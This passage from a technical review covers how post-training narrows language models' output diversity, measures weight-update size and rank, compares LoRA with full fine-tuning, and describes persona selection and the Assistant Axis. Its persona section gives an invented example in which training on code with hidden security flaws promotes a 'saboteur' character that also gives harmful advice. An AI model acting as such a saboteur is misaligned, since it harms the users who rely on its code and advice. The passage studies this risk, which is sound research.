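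This supports part of the selected-region idea. Without any change to its weights, the base model already had low-entropy continuations for assistant-like openings. If fine-tuning only selected a region of the pretrained distribution, the base model's branching factor after such an opening would be a better benchmark than its branching factor on a bare question, which includes its uncertainty about what kind of document to write.

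The experiment cannot show that tuning works only by choosing openings, because the branching factor tends to fall as any response continues. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models. Some of the drop after an assistant's opening may therefore have nothing to do with assistants, and an equally long opening from a recipe or a news report would be a useful control. The procedure also intervened where the base model was most uncertain, which can lower the average entropy whatever word is inserted.

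Two models with similar branching factors can still favour different continuations. A stricter test would give the base and tuned models the same opening and compare their full distributions at every later position. In the token-level comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning, the SFT model still differed from its base well after the opening.

### Formats, ideas and probabilities

A model's answers can narrow because it uses fewer formats, because it expresses fewer distinct ideas, or because it puts more probability on some versions of the same content. If each response has one format and one main idea, its entropy splits exactly:

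H(response) = H(format) + H(idea, given the format) + H(wording, given both)

Suppose a base model has four equally likely formats, eight equally likely ideas in each and 1,000 equally likely wordings of each idea. The three entropy terms are 1.39, 2.08 and 6.91 nats. If tuning only selects one format, it removes only the first term. If it also removes seven of that format's eight ideas, the entropy falls by another 2.08 nats. Over a 300-token response, this is only 0.007 nats per token and lowers the branching factor by about 0.7%. A large loss of ideas can therefore have little effect on the branching factor.

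The best evidence that the assistant uses fewer formats is the sharp drop in the branching factor at the start of responses, where a model usually settles on one. Part of this drop may come from the chat template rather than the weights, since *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that chat templates reduce diversity.

To measure how varied a model's ideas are, researchers compare the meanings of its responses. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. They used a separate network to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between these lists. Across 15 tasks, the average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to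 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished assistants. The effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The variety of words and phrases stayed stable or rose, so the assistants were expressing similar content in varied language.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the narrowing remained when they compared only correct responses. The share that remained was 83% for following precise formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another. Removing errors counts as selection if the assistant region includes only correct answers, and as reshaping otherwise.

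Diversity also falls in creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. On story prompts, the effective number of different responses fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the assistants, although a judge model rated the assistants' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Different models also converge on the same content. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a task that calls for unrelated words. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in the Llama, Phi and Qwen families.

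The clearest tests of sharper probabilities use prompts with a fixed list of valid answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama-3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The tuned models strongly favoured 7 and deviated from uniform roughly ten times as much or more. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

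West and Potts also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent could see the model's move probabilities and played the move that beats its most likely one. In a version of hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the base model and for successive stages of Tulu, an open post-training recipe. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

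| Llama-3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full recipe, with reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

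SFT made the models more predictable in both games, but much more so in hide-and-seek. Every model chose from the same list of moves, so the change cannot be due to the models using fewer formats.

The same study found that sharper probabilities can make writing less original. In poetry contests on four topics, human judges rated a poem from the 70-billion-parameter base model the most original every time, but never the most pleasant. The tuned models in these contests had received preference training as well as SFT.

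Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, isolated the effect of the SFT weights. They asked models to choose options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, so a model that always chose A in this example would have an error of 0.30. For OLMo-2, Olmo 3's predecessor, they scaled the weight change from SFT by different amounts and added it to the base model. They kept the prompt fixed, so the chat template cannot account for the results. The average error over five targets rose from 0.236 with none of the change to 0.317 with all of it, and to 0.410 with 1.25 times the change. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.40 to 0.55.

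Not all further training has the same effect. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.168, slightly below its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.540.

### How much narrowing comes from each stage

Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages can separate the effect of SFT from that of later training. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, made this comparison for OLMo-2-7B. They gave a separate base model ten responses to the same prompt, one after another. If the responses share ideas or phrases, later ones become easier to predict. The diversity score is the number of bits per byte needed to predict the last response, multiplied by a coherence score that keeps random text from counting as diverse.

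The table compares this result with two other studies. Each figure is a percentage of the base model's value.

| Model | Measure | Loss from SFT | Further loss from later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Khoriaty and colleagues' score, general instructions | 32% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Khoriaty and colleagues' score, NoveltyBench prompts | 23% | 14% |
| Model from the RLHFlow project | Yang and colleagues' branching factor, stories | 42% | 4% |
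| Olmo 3 Think | Karouzos and colleagues' distance in meaning | 62% | 0% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Karouzos and colleagues' distance in meaning | 38% | 28% |

SFT caused most of the loss in every row, but there are exceptions. Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor of OLMo-2 on stories. They attribute a 42.3% drop to SFT and a 20.5% drop to DPO for the 7-billion-parameter model, but a 14.9% drop to SFT and a 25.6% drop to DPO for the 13-billion-parameter model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

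SFT's share also seems smaller when the list of answers is fixed. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2, the error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so SFT accounted for about 41% of the total increase. In the games above, it accounted for 21% to 58% of the total loss. This is probably because the studies in the table also count the loss of formats. Khoriaty and colleagues, for example, gave the base model raw prompts and the tuned models a chat template. SFT may therefore remove most of the unwanted formats, while later training does more of the sharpening among the remaining answers. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks.

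SFT can narrow or widen the range of a model's answers, depending on its data. The reasoning examples used to train Olmo 3 Think came from only two teacher models. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and was trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, explain why. They measure the *collision probability* C, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical, or their expected similarity when exact matches are too rare. They prove that

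|C(examples) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(examples‖model)

If SFT brings the model close to the distribution that produced the examples, the model's diversity must approach that distribution's. When the KL divergence between them is 0.04 nats, their collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.2. At 1 nat or more, the bound is uninformative, because probabilities never differ by more than 1. The bound is therefore useful for short answers but usually not for whole conversations, where the divergence can be tens of nats.

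In one study, researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers from human surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. They measured collision probability, the chance that two sampled answers match. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level on the surveys. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On the programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and fine-tuning raised the low values and lowered the high ones toward it. The SFT objective itself therefore does not favour narrow answers. An assistant dataset with one polished response per prompt, often from only a few teachers, trains the model toward a narrow range of answers.

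Preference training can narrow answers even when the data contain many good ones. In a model by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, human raters reward useful responses but also favour familiar text. If α is the strength of that preference and β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy among equally useful responses is

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

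Here p is the starting model. With γ = 5, two equally useful answers with starting probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%. Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters gave higher helpfulness scores to text to which a base model assigned higher probability, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. The sharpening never changes which answer is most probable, so it is consistent with the exaggerated preference for 7.

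### Restoring diversity with prompts

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it often fails. On some of Jang and colleagues' targets, GPT-4o's most probable answer led the second by more than 14 nats, making it over a million times as probable. Restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, far above the service's maximum of 2. A temperature that high would also make many irrelevant tokens plausible. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

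Changing the request works better. Zhang and colleagues' method, *verbalized sampling*, asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, instead of one response. In creative writing, this made diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Models asked directly to name a US state kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were only 0.12 nats from the frequencies of state names in a large pretraining corpus.

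The stated probabilities may not be essential to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

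A list also differs from a set of independent samples because the model produces each item after the previous ones and can avoid repeating them. West and Potts observed this when they asked models for ten random numbers at once. The tuned models' numbers were much more evenly spread than when the models gave one number at a time, but their sequences most often contained no repeats. Truly random sequences most often contained three repeats, as did the base models' sequences.

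Jang and colleagues compared ten ways of prompting GPT-4o. The eight that asked for one answer per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even when the prompt named the bias or told the model to reason step by step. Asking for a list of examples or a table of probabilities reduced the error to 0.03. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the target probabilities. Their survey test, which used 100 opinion questions, is more informative. GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it was asked to estimate how the public had answered, and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people.

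These results suggest that tuned models can still produce many alternatives, but they do not show that the alternatives keep much probability under the original prompt. Asking for a list changes the output distribution, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance after a direct request can appear reliably in a list.

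## Measurements of weights: how small the update is

The claim that fine-tuning changes a model only a little can also refer to its weights. Subtracting the pretrained checkpoint from the fine-tuned one gives the exact change in every weight and requires no prompts or samples. It is much harder to infer changes in behaviour from the size and structure of that difference.

### Size and stable rank

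Most of a language model's weights are entries in matrices. The norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If W is a matrix before fine-tuning and ΔW is the change fine-tuning makes to it, the *relative update size* is ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖. For example, W might have rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), and ΔW rows (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3). The norms are then 5 and 0.51, so the relative update size is 10.2%.

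The *singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into independent parts. Each part maps one input direction, the right singular vector, to one output direction, the left singular vector, with a strength called the *singular value*. In the example, ΔW multiplies inputs along (1, 1) by 0.5 and inputs along (1, −1) by 0.1, so its singular values are 0.5 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.26, the squared norm, which researchers call the matrix's energy.

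*Stable rank* is the energy divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁² = 0.26 / 0.25 = 1.04

The update has two directions, but one accounts for nearly all of it. To compare matrices of different shapes, researchers divide by the largest possible rank, here 2, which gives 0.52. The figures below use this fraction.

### Updates compared with random matrices

A stable rank is hard to interpret alone, because even a matrix of pure noise has some directions stronger than others. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, therefore compared fine-tuning updates with random matrices of the same shape. For a large square random matrix, the stable rank is about 0.25, and for elongated ones it is higher. The table gives averages over the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Altaf fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction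 examples:

| Measure, as a fraction of the maximum | SFT update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 |
| Effective rank, based on entropy | 0.816 | 0.928 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 0.541 | 0.716 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 |

By the first measure, which counts singular values above a 1% threshold, the update is almost full rank, like noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct because real updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. For example, if a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 99 singular values of 0.1, all 100 pass the threshold, but the stable rank is only 1.99.

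For a released assistant, the best evidence about SFT comes from OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage:

| Stage | Relative update size | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Entries with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 | 0.0% |
| SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 | 38.8% |
| DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 | 51.6% |

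SFT accounts for almost all of the change from the base model to the finished assistant. The total change matches the SFT update in size and stable rank to within 0.001. Across seven other releases, whose training often went beyond SFT, the update from base model to assistant was between 1.2% and 12.7% of the size of the weights. Continued pretraining that turned general models into code or mathematics specialists involved far more training and produced much larger updates, between 89% and 156%.

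Altaf first had to find the right base model for the OLMo 2 SFT model. The main release of the base had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the SFT model, as two unrelated networks would, so Altaf used a checkpoint from late in pretraining, which had a similarity of 0.995. Yet the difference between the main release and the SFT model had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 for the update from the late checkpoint. A low stable rank evidently does not prove that one model was fine-tuned from the other.

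A concentrated update is not a sign of assistant training either. Altaf also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Wikipedia articles, on Python code and on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled, matching the number of training tokens. The stable rank was 0.093 for Wikipedia, 0.094 for code and 0.042 for the shuffled articles, compared with 0.097 for SFT. In a smaller model, SFT fell between Wikipedia and code. The shuffled text, from which a model can learn almost nothing beyond word frequencies, produced the most concentrated update in both models, and Altaf could not establish why.

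The size of the update mostly reflected how long training ran. The total norm was 10.4 for SFT and 6.3 for code, but the code run lasted only 680 steps, against 1,840 for SFT. When Altaf trained on code for 1,820 steps, the norm reached 10.1. DPO produced a norm of 1.37, with under a third as many steps as SFT and a quarter of the learning rate. The norm was still 1.37 when Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected responses in half of the DPO pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The small DPO and reinforcement learning updates in OLMo 2 may therefore be due as much to gentle training settings as to what the model was being trained to do.

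The direction of the update did depend on the data. The updates from two SFT runs with different random seeds and data samples had a cosine similarity of 0.189, while those from SFT and Wikipedia training had a similarity of 0.006. The two SFT runs shared 19% of their examples, which could explain part of their similarity.

### How rounding affects the rank

Developers usually store weights in a format called bf16, which keeps about two or three decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If a training step adds 0.00001 to such a weight and the program stores the result in bf16, the result rounds back to the old value, and the next step starts from there. For this reason, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed in Altaf's first runs. The later runs kept the weights in a more precise format.

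Rounding also inflates rank counts when the update is tiny. It adds a small, nearly random error to each weight, and a random matrix has many directions of similar strength, so the errors raise the number of singular values counted. In OLMo 2's DPO update, 91% of the singular values passed the 1% threshold, but only 13% were larger than any that rounding alone produced in a simulation. For the reinforcement learning update, only 3% were. Reports that such updates are "nearly full rank" may partly reflect the precision at which the weights were stored. Stable rank largely ignores the weak directions that rounding adds, and the SFT update is large enough that rounding matters little.

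### A random change of the same size

A small weight update can change a model's behaviour a lot. Altaf tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, whose full post-training update is 12.7% of the size of its weights. For each matrix, Altaf added a random update with the same norm as the real one to the base model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. When the random update had the same singular values as the real one, but in random directions, accuracy was 5.8%. The real update produced an assistant that solved 64.5% of the problems in its own chat format.

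The experiment also undermines an argument by Taiqiang Wu and colleagues that post-training is superficial. They found that the effective rank of the weight matrices hardly changes between a base model and its assistant. In Qwen3-0.6B the change was 0.13%, but the random update that ruined the model changed the effective rank by only 0.5%. The effective rank of W mostly reflects the original weights, so an update of this size barely changes it, whether the update is useful or destructive.

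The random update damaged the model's mathematics scores, but the real, useful update moved the model further from its original predictions on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, the base model's *perplexity*, the exponential of its average loss per token, was 18.1. The random update raised it to 33.1, an increase in average loss of 0.60 nats per token, and the real one raised it to 50.1, an increase of 1.02 nats. Qwen3's post-training included more than SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this increase SFT caused.

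### Singular values and singular vectors

A more detailed approach compares the singular values and vectors of the complete weight matrices before and after training. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, report two regularities. The singular values all grow or shrink by nearly the same factor α, and the left and right singular vectors turn in nearly the same way. As a formula, where U and V hold the singular vectors, Σ holds the singular values and Q is a rotation:

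W_tuned ≈ (UQ) · (αΣ) · (VQ)ᵀ

He and Cao's two main tuned models both start from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One is its instruction-tuned version, whose training also included reinforcement learning. The other was trained by SFT on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. To test the formula, He and Cao replaced the tuned models' singular values with scaled copies of the base model's. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics changed only from 85.1% to 85.6%. When they instead used singular values from a differently trained Qwen model, its accuracy fell to zero.

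He and Cao then tested the rotations in the attention layers by keeping the tuned singular vectors on one side of each matrix and restoring the base model's on the other. The models produced nonsense and scored zero on every benchmark. Applying the same rotation to both sides brought the instruction-tuned model back to 84.5%. They conclude that the matched rotations encode what post-training teaches.

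However, a small update forces the rotations to match, whatever the training data. Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.99), and an update adds 0.01 to each of the two zeros. The relative update size is only 1%, but the singular vectors on both sides turn by 32 degrees because nearly equal singular values make their directions easy to mix. Turning only one side by 32 degrees would change the matrix by 55% of its size. A 1% update can't do that, so the two sides have to turn together. This also makes the zero scores less surprising, since undoing one rotation can change a matrix far more than fine-tuning did. He and Cao's comparison pair, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, lacks matched rotations, but Altaf measured the difference between those two models at 156% of the size of the weights.

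Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the base model's singular vectors as fixed coordinates. They write each update as P = UᵀΔWV. The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing directions, and the off-diagonal entries connect existing input patterns to different output patterns. If the matrix isn't square, the update also has a part outside these coordinates that lets the layer use inputs it previously ignored or write outputs it previously could not.

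In the first example, the diagonal part is the two entries of 0.3, and the off-diagonal part is the two entries of 0.2. The off-diagonal part alone turns the singular vectors by about 11 degrees but changes the singular values by only about 1%.

Qi and colleagues applied this method to 12 sequences of models. The singular values before and after each stage had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. A cosine ignores uniform scaling, so this agrees with He and Cao's first observation. Qi and colleagues then rebuilt tuned models without the diagonal part and tested them mainly on mathematics. Training had improved the score by at least one point in 25 stages, ten of which were SFT. For 24 of those 25 stages, the rebuilt model scored within 4.3 points of the full model.

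This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most of these cases the diagonal part held only about 1% of the update's energy or less. A random update to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix would put just 0.1% of its energy on the diagonal. Removing an equally large random part also had little effect in these cases. Two sequences had larger diagonal parts and so gave a real test, but their results conflicted. In one, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. In the other, removing the diagonal part lowered performance by 20.3 points.

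That second case was the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is also one of He and Cao's main models. Without the diagonal part, its answers repeatedly expressed doubt about its solutions, and the average count of "Wait" per answer rose from 46 to 172. Yet when He and Cao replaced the same model's singular values with scaled versions of the base model's, its accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 62.9% to 69.5%. The interventions differ, since a large rotation also changes diagonal entries, and deleting those entries does not restore the old singular values. He and Cao also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which favours any change that shortens long answers.

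The studies also interpret the scaling differently. He and Cao regard it as a temperature control for attention. An attention layer weights earlier tokens with a softmax over scores, and each score is a product of outputs from two matrices. If both matrices grow by 5%, the scores grow by about 10%, and attention concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens. Qi and colleagues find that most gains remain without the diagonal changes, so scaling may affect a model's confidence and the length of its answers but not be necessary for its skill.

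The papers disagree most sharply about whether tuning only rearranges directions that a matrix already uses. He and Cao's formula implies that it does. Qi and colleagues find that a substantial part of an update can lie outside those directions, and that this part alone often recovers much of the improvement, although its contribution varies more after SFT than after reinforcement learning. The claim that tuning only rotates existing directions is therefore too strong for single matrices. The network as a whole might still gain no new features, because other layers could already use the directions that one layer did not.

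### Few trainable parameters

The idea that a small update is enough came from limiting what training could change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a short list of numbers z instead of the weights θ:

θ = θ₀ + Rz

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights and R is a fixed random matrix that spreads the numbers in z across all the weights. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the shortest length of z that reaches a chosen fraction of full fine-tuning's performance. With a z of only 200 numbers, RoBERTa reached 90% of full fine-tuning's performance at judging whether two sentences were paraphrases. Choosing between two labels requires much less of a model than writing as an assistant. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions after the same number of pretraining updates. A low intrinsic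 dimension doesn't imply a small update, because R lets even 200 numbers move every weight.

About six months later, *LoRA* (2021) applied a similar restriction to each matrix separately. Its low-rank update, which the kernel results also cover, is built from two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

Here α is a scaling constant and r is the rank of the update. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, setting r = 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, the method could reduce the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and performed at least as well as full fine-tuning.

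An update with few trainable parameters can still have a high rank. *HyperAdapt* (Gurung and Campbell, 2025) trains only one scaling factor for each row and each column of W. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 trainable numbers, but the update can change all million weights and have full rank. On a set of language tasks, this method scored 86.9 with 0.1 million trainable parameters. LoRA scored 85.0 with the same number and 87.8 with eight times as many, and full fine-tuning of 355 million parameters scored 88.9. Parameter count, rank and norm are three different measures of an update's size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a fourth, program length in bits.

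### When low-rank training matches full training

If LoRA learns an assistant dataset as well as full fine-tuning does, then SFT does not need a high-rank update. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this on instruction and reasoning datasets with ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at almost the same rate. Low-rank runs followed the same curve at first, then fell behind, with lower ranks falling behind sooner.

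They explain this in terms of capacity. Neural networks can store roughly 2 bits per parameter after long training, and typical text has a loss of about 1 bit per token, so memorising it takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and can store about 6 million bits, while a dataset the size of LIMA's, with 750,000 tokens, would need at most about 750,000 bits. By this estimate, even the smallest adapter has more than enough capacity for a short SFT run, though a short run might not use it efficiently. LoRA also had to cover the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and in some settings it did worse with large batches, whatever the rank.

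O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 matched settings, using nine models and four business datasets of 5,000 examples each. LoRA never had a lower loss than full fine-tuning, but it achieved a median of 98% of the improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters. The average gap in loss narrowed from 0.008 nats per token in the smallest model to 0.003 in a 32-billion-parameter model. In separate tests, raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and then made little difference.

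Learning rates explain some of the apparent disagreement in this literature. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with about 10 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at about 33. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), with learning rates set in advance, full fine-tuning classified prompts as safe or unsafe with 84.6% accuracy and LoRA with 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. A later search over learning rates showed that the preset ones had lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly found that several variants of LoRA reached about the same peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate.

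These results show that a low-rank update can be enough, but full fine-tuning does not produce one. When Altaf deleted the weakest directions of Qwen3-0.6B's update, which held 1.1% of its energy, accuracy did not measurably change. Keeping only the strongest directions, which held 41% of the energy, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%. The weaker directions together therefore contribute some of the benefit, though training under a rank limit might have achieved it another way.

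Fine-tuned models with equal loss can also differ from each other. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", which are strong singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning did not add them, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 in one test. Even so, LoRA can change the model's outputs less than full fine-tuning does. In a chemistry experiment in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), full fine-tuning produced the largest KL divergence per token from the starting model, and LoRA produced a substantially smaller one.

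### Drift in weights and drift in outputs

Checkpoints from pretraining offer a way to compare the two kinds of distance over time. Kishino and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. For each model they measured how the squared distance from a starting checkpoint grew with the number of steps t:

squared distance ∝ tᶜ

The *diffusion exponent* c is 1 for a random walk. They calculated it once for the weights and once for the log-likelihood vectors described earlier, where the squared distance is an estimate of KL divergence:

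| Pythia model | Exponent in weights | Exponent in log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Ten times as many steps produce ten times the squared distance with an exponent of 1, but only 1.6 times with an exponent of 0.2. The weights kept moving while the models' predictions stayed in a fairly small region, although the contrast was weaker in the larger models.

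Kishino and colleagues suggest that many weight settings produce nearly the same outputs, so a long path through weight space stays within a small region of output space. The shuffled hidden units mentioned earlier are one source of these duplicates. A low exponent could also arise if training noise made the outputs fluctuate around a stable average, because any two checkpoints would then differ by a similar amount however far apart they were. Either way, the distance between weights is a poor guide to the change in predictions. The checkpoints come from late pretraining, when the training data stay the same and the loss has nearly levelled off. SFT changes the data and the objective, so a weight change of the same size may affect the outputs much more.

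DPO, the stage after SFT, changed OLMo 2's weights much less than SFT did but had at least as large an effect on one measured behaviour. In OLMo 2 1B, SFT changed the weights by a tenth of their size. The DPO update was about a twenty-fifth as large as the SFT update, too small to stand out clearly from rounding error. But in Jang and colleagues' tests of whether OLMo-2 models follow stated probabilities, DPO added slightly more error than SFT had. The comparison is rough because the weight measurements cover only the 1-billion-parameter model.

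## Activations and personas: is there an assistant region inside the network?

A network uses its weights to compute activations, and uses those to compute its output probabilities. If a base model already represents the kinds of characters who produce text, fine-tuning might select one of them, and researchers could look for that character in the activations. The assistant region defined earlier is a set of texts, so a pattern in the activations is evidence about that region only if changing the pattern also changes what the model writes.

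### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave this idea its fullest statement, the *persona selection model*. To predict text by many real people and fictional characters, a network learns a distribution over characters, or *personas*. This includes hypotheses about the character called "Assistant" in a dialogue with a user, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then refines the Assistant, with each training example serving as evidence. If an example pairs prompt x with response y, the characters likely to answer x with y gain weight:

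new weight of c ∝ old weight of c · p(y | x, c)

Suppose there are only three candidates, and the training examples are ordinary coding requests answered with code that contains a security flaw nobody asked for. All the numbers here are invented:

| Character | Weight before training | Probability of adding such a flaw | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90% | 0.01 | 32% | 2% |
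| Careless beginner | 7% | 0.10 | 25% | 13% |
| Saboteur | 3% | 0.40 | 43% | 86% |

After two examples, the saboteur is by far the most likely character. A saboteur would also give harmful advice about health or money, so such advice becomes more likely too, even though no example mentioned either subject.

If training changes only the characters' weights, it can move the model only so far. The base model's distribution is a weighted sum over characters, so it gives any response at least w times the probability that a character with weight w gives it. Moving all the weight to that character therefore produces a KL(tuned‖base) of at most −ln w nats per response, however long the response is. For the saboteur, the limit is 3.5 nats. A larger divergence would mean that training had also reshaped the character by changing how it writes. The persona selection model allows for this, since it describes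 post-training as both selecting and refining the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, in which fine-tuning only conditions the base model on new evidence, and judge it somewhat too strong.

Gradient descent resembles this Bayesian update in one respect. If the three weights come from a softmax over three logits, an SFT step changes each logit by the learning rate times the change Bayes' rule would make to that character's weight. For the first example, those changes in weight are −0.58, +0.18 and +0.40, so training pushes toward the saboteur. But each further pass of SFT over the same data changes the logits again, even though a repeated example adds no evidence under Bayes' rule. The final weights therefore depend on the training settings as well as the evidence.

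### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters in the activations of three finished assistants: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their results therefore include the effects of all post-training. The method had five steps:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five system prompts for each. A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation.
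2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also answered them as its ordinary self.
3. A judge model labelled how fully each response expressed its role, and the researchers discarded those that did not express it.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens in the remaining responses, which gave one or two vectors per role.
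5. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors varied most.

Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters toward one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the evaluator end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

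Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. It pointed in much the same direction as the main component (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer). However, all the role directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the response.

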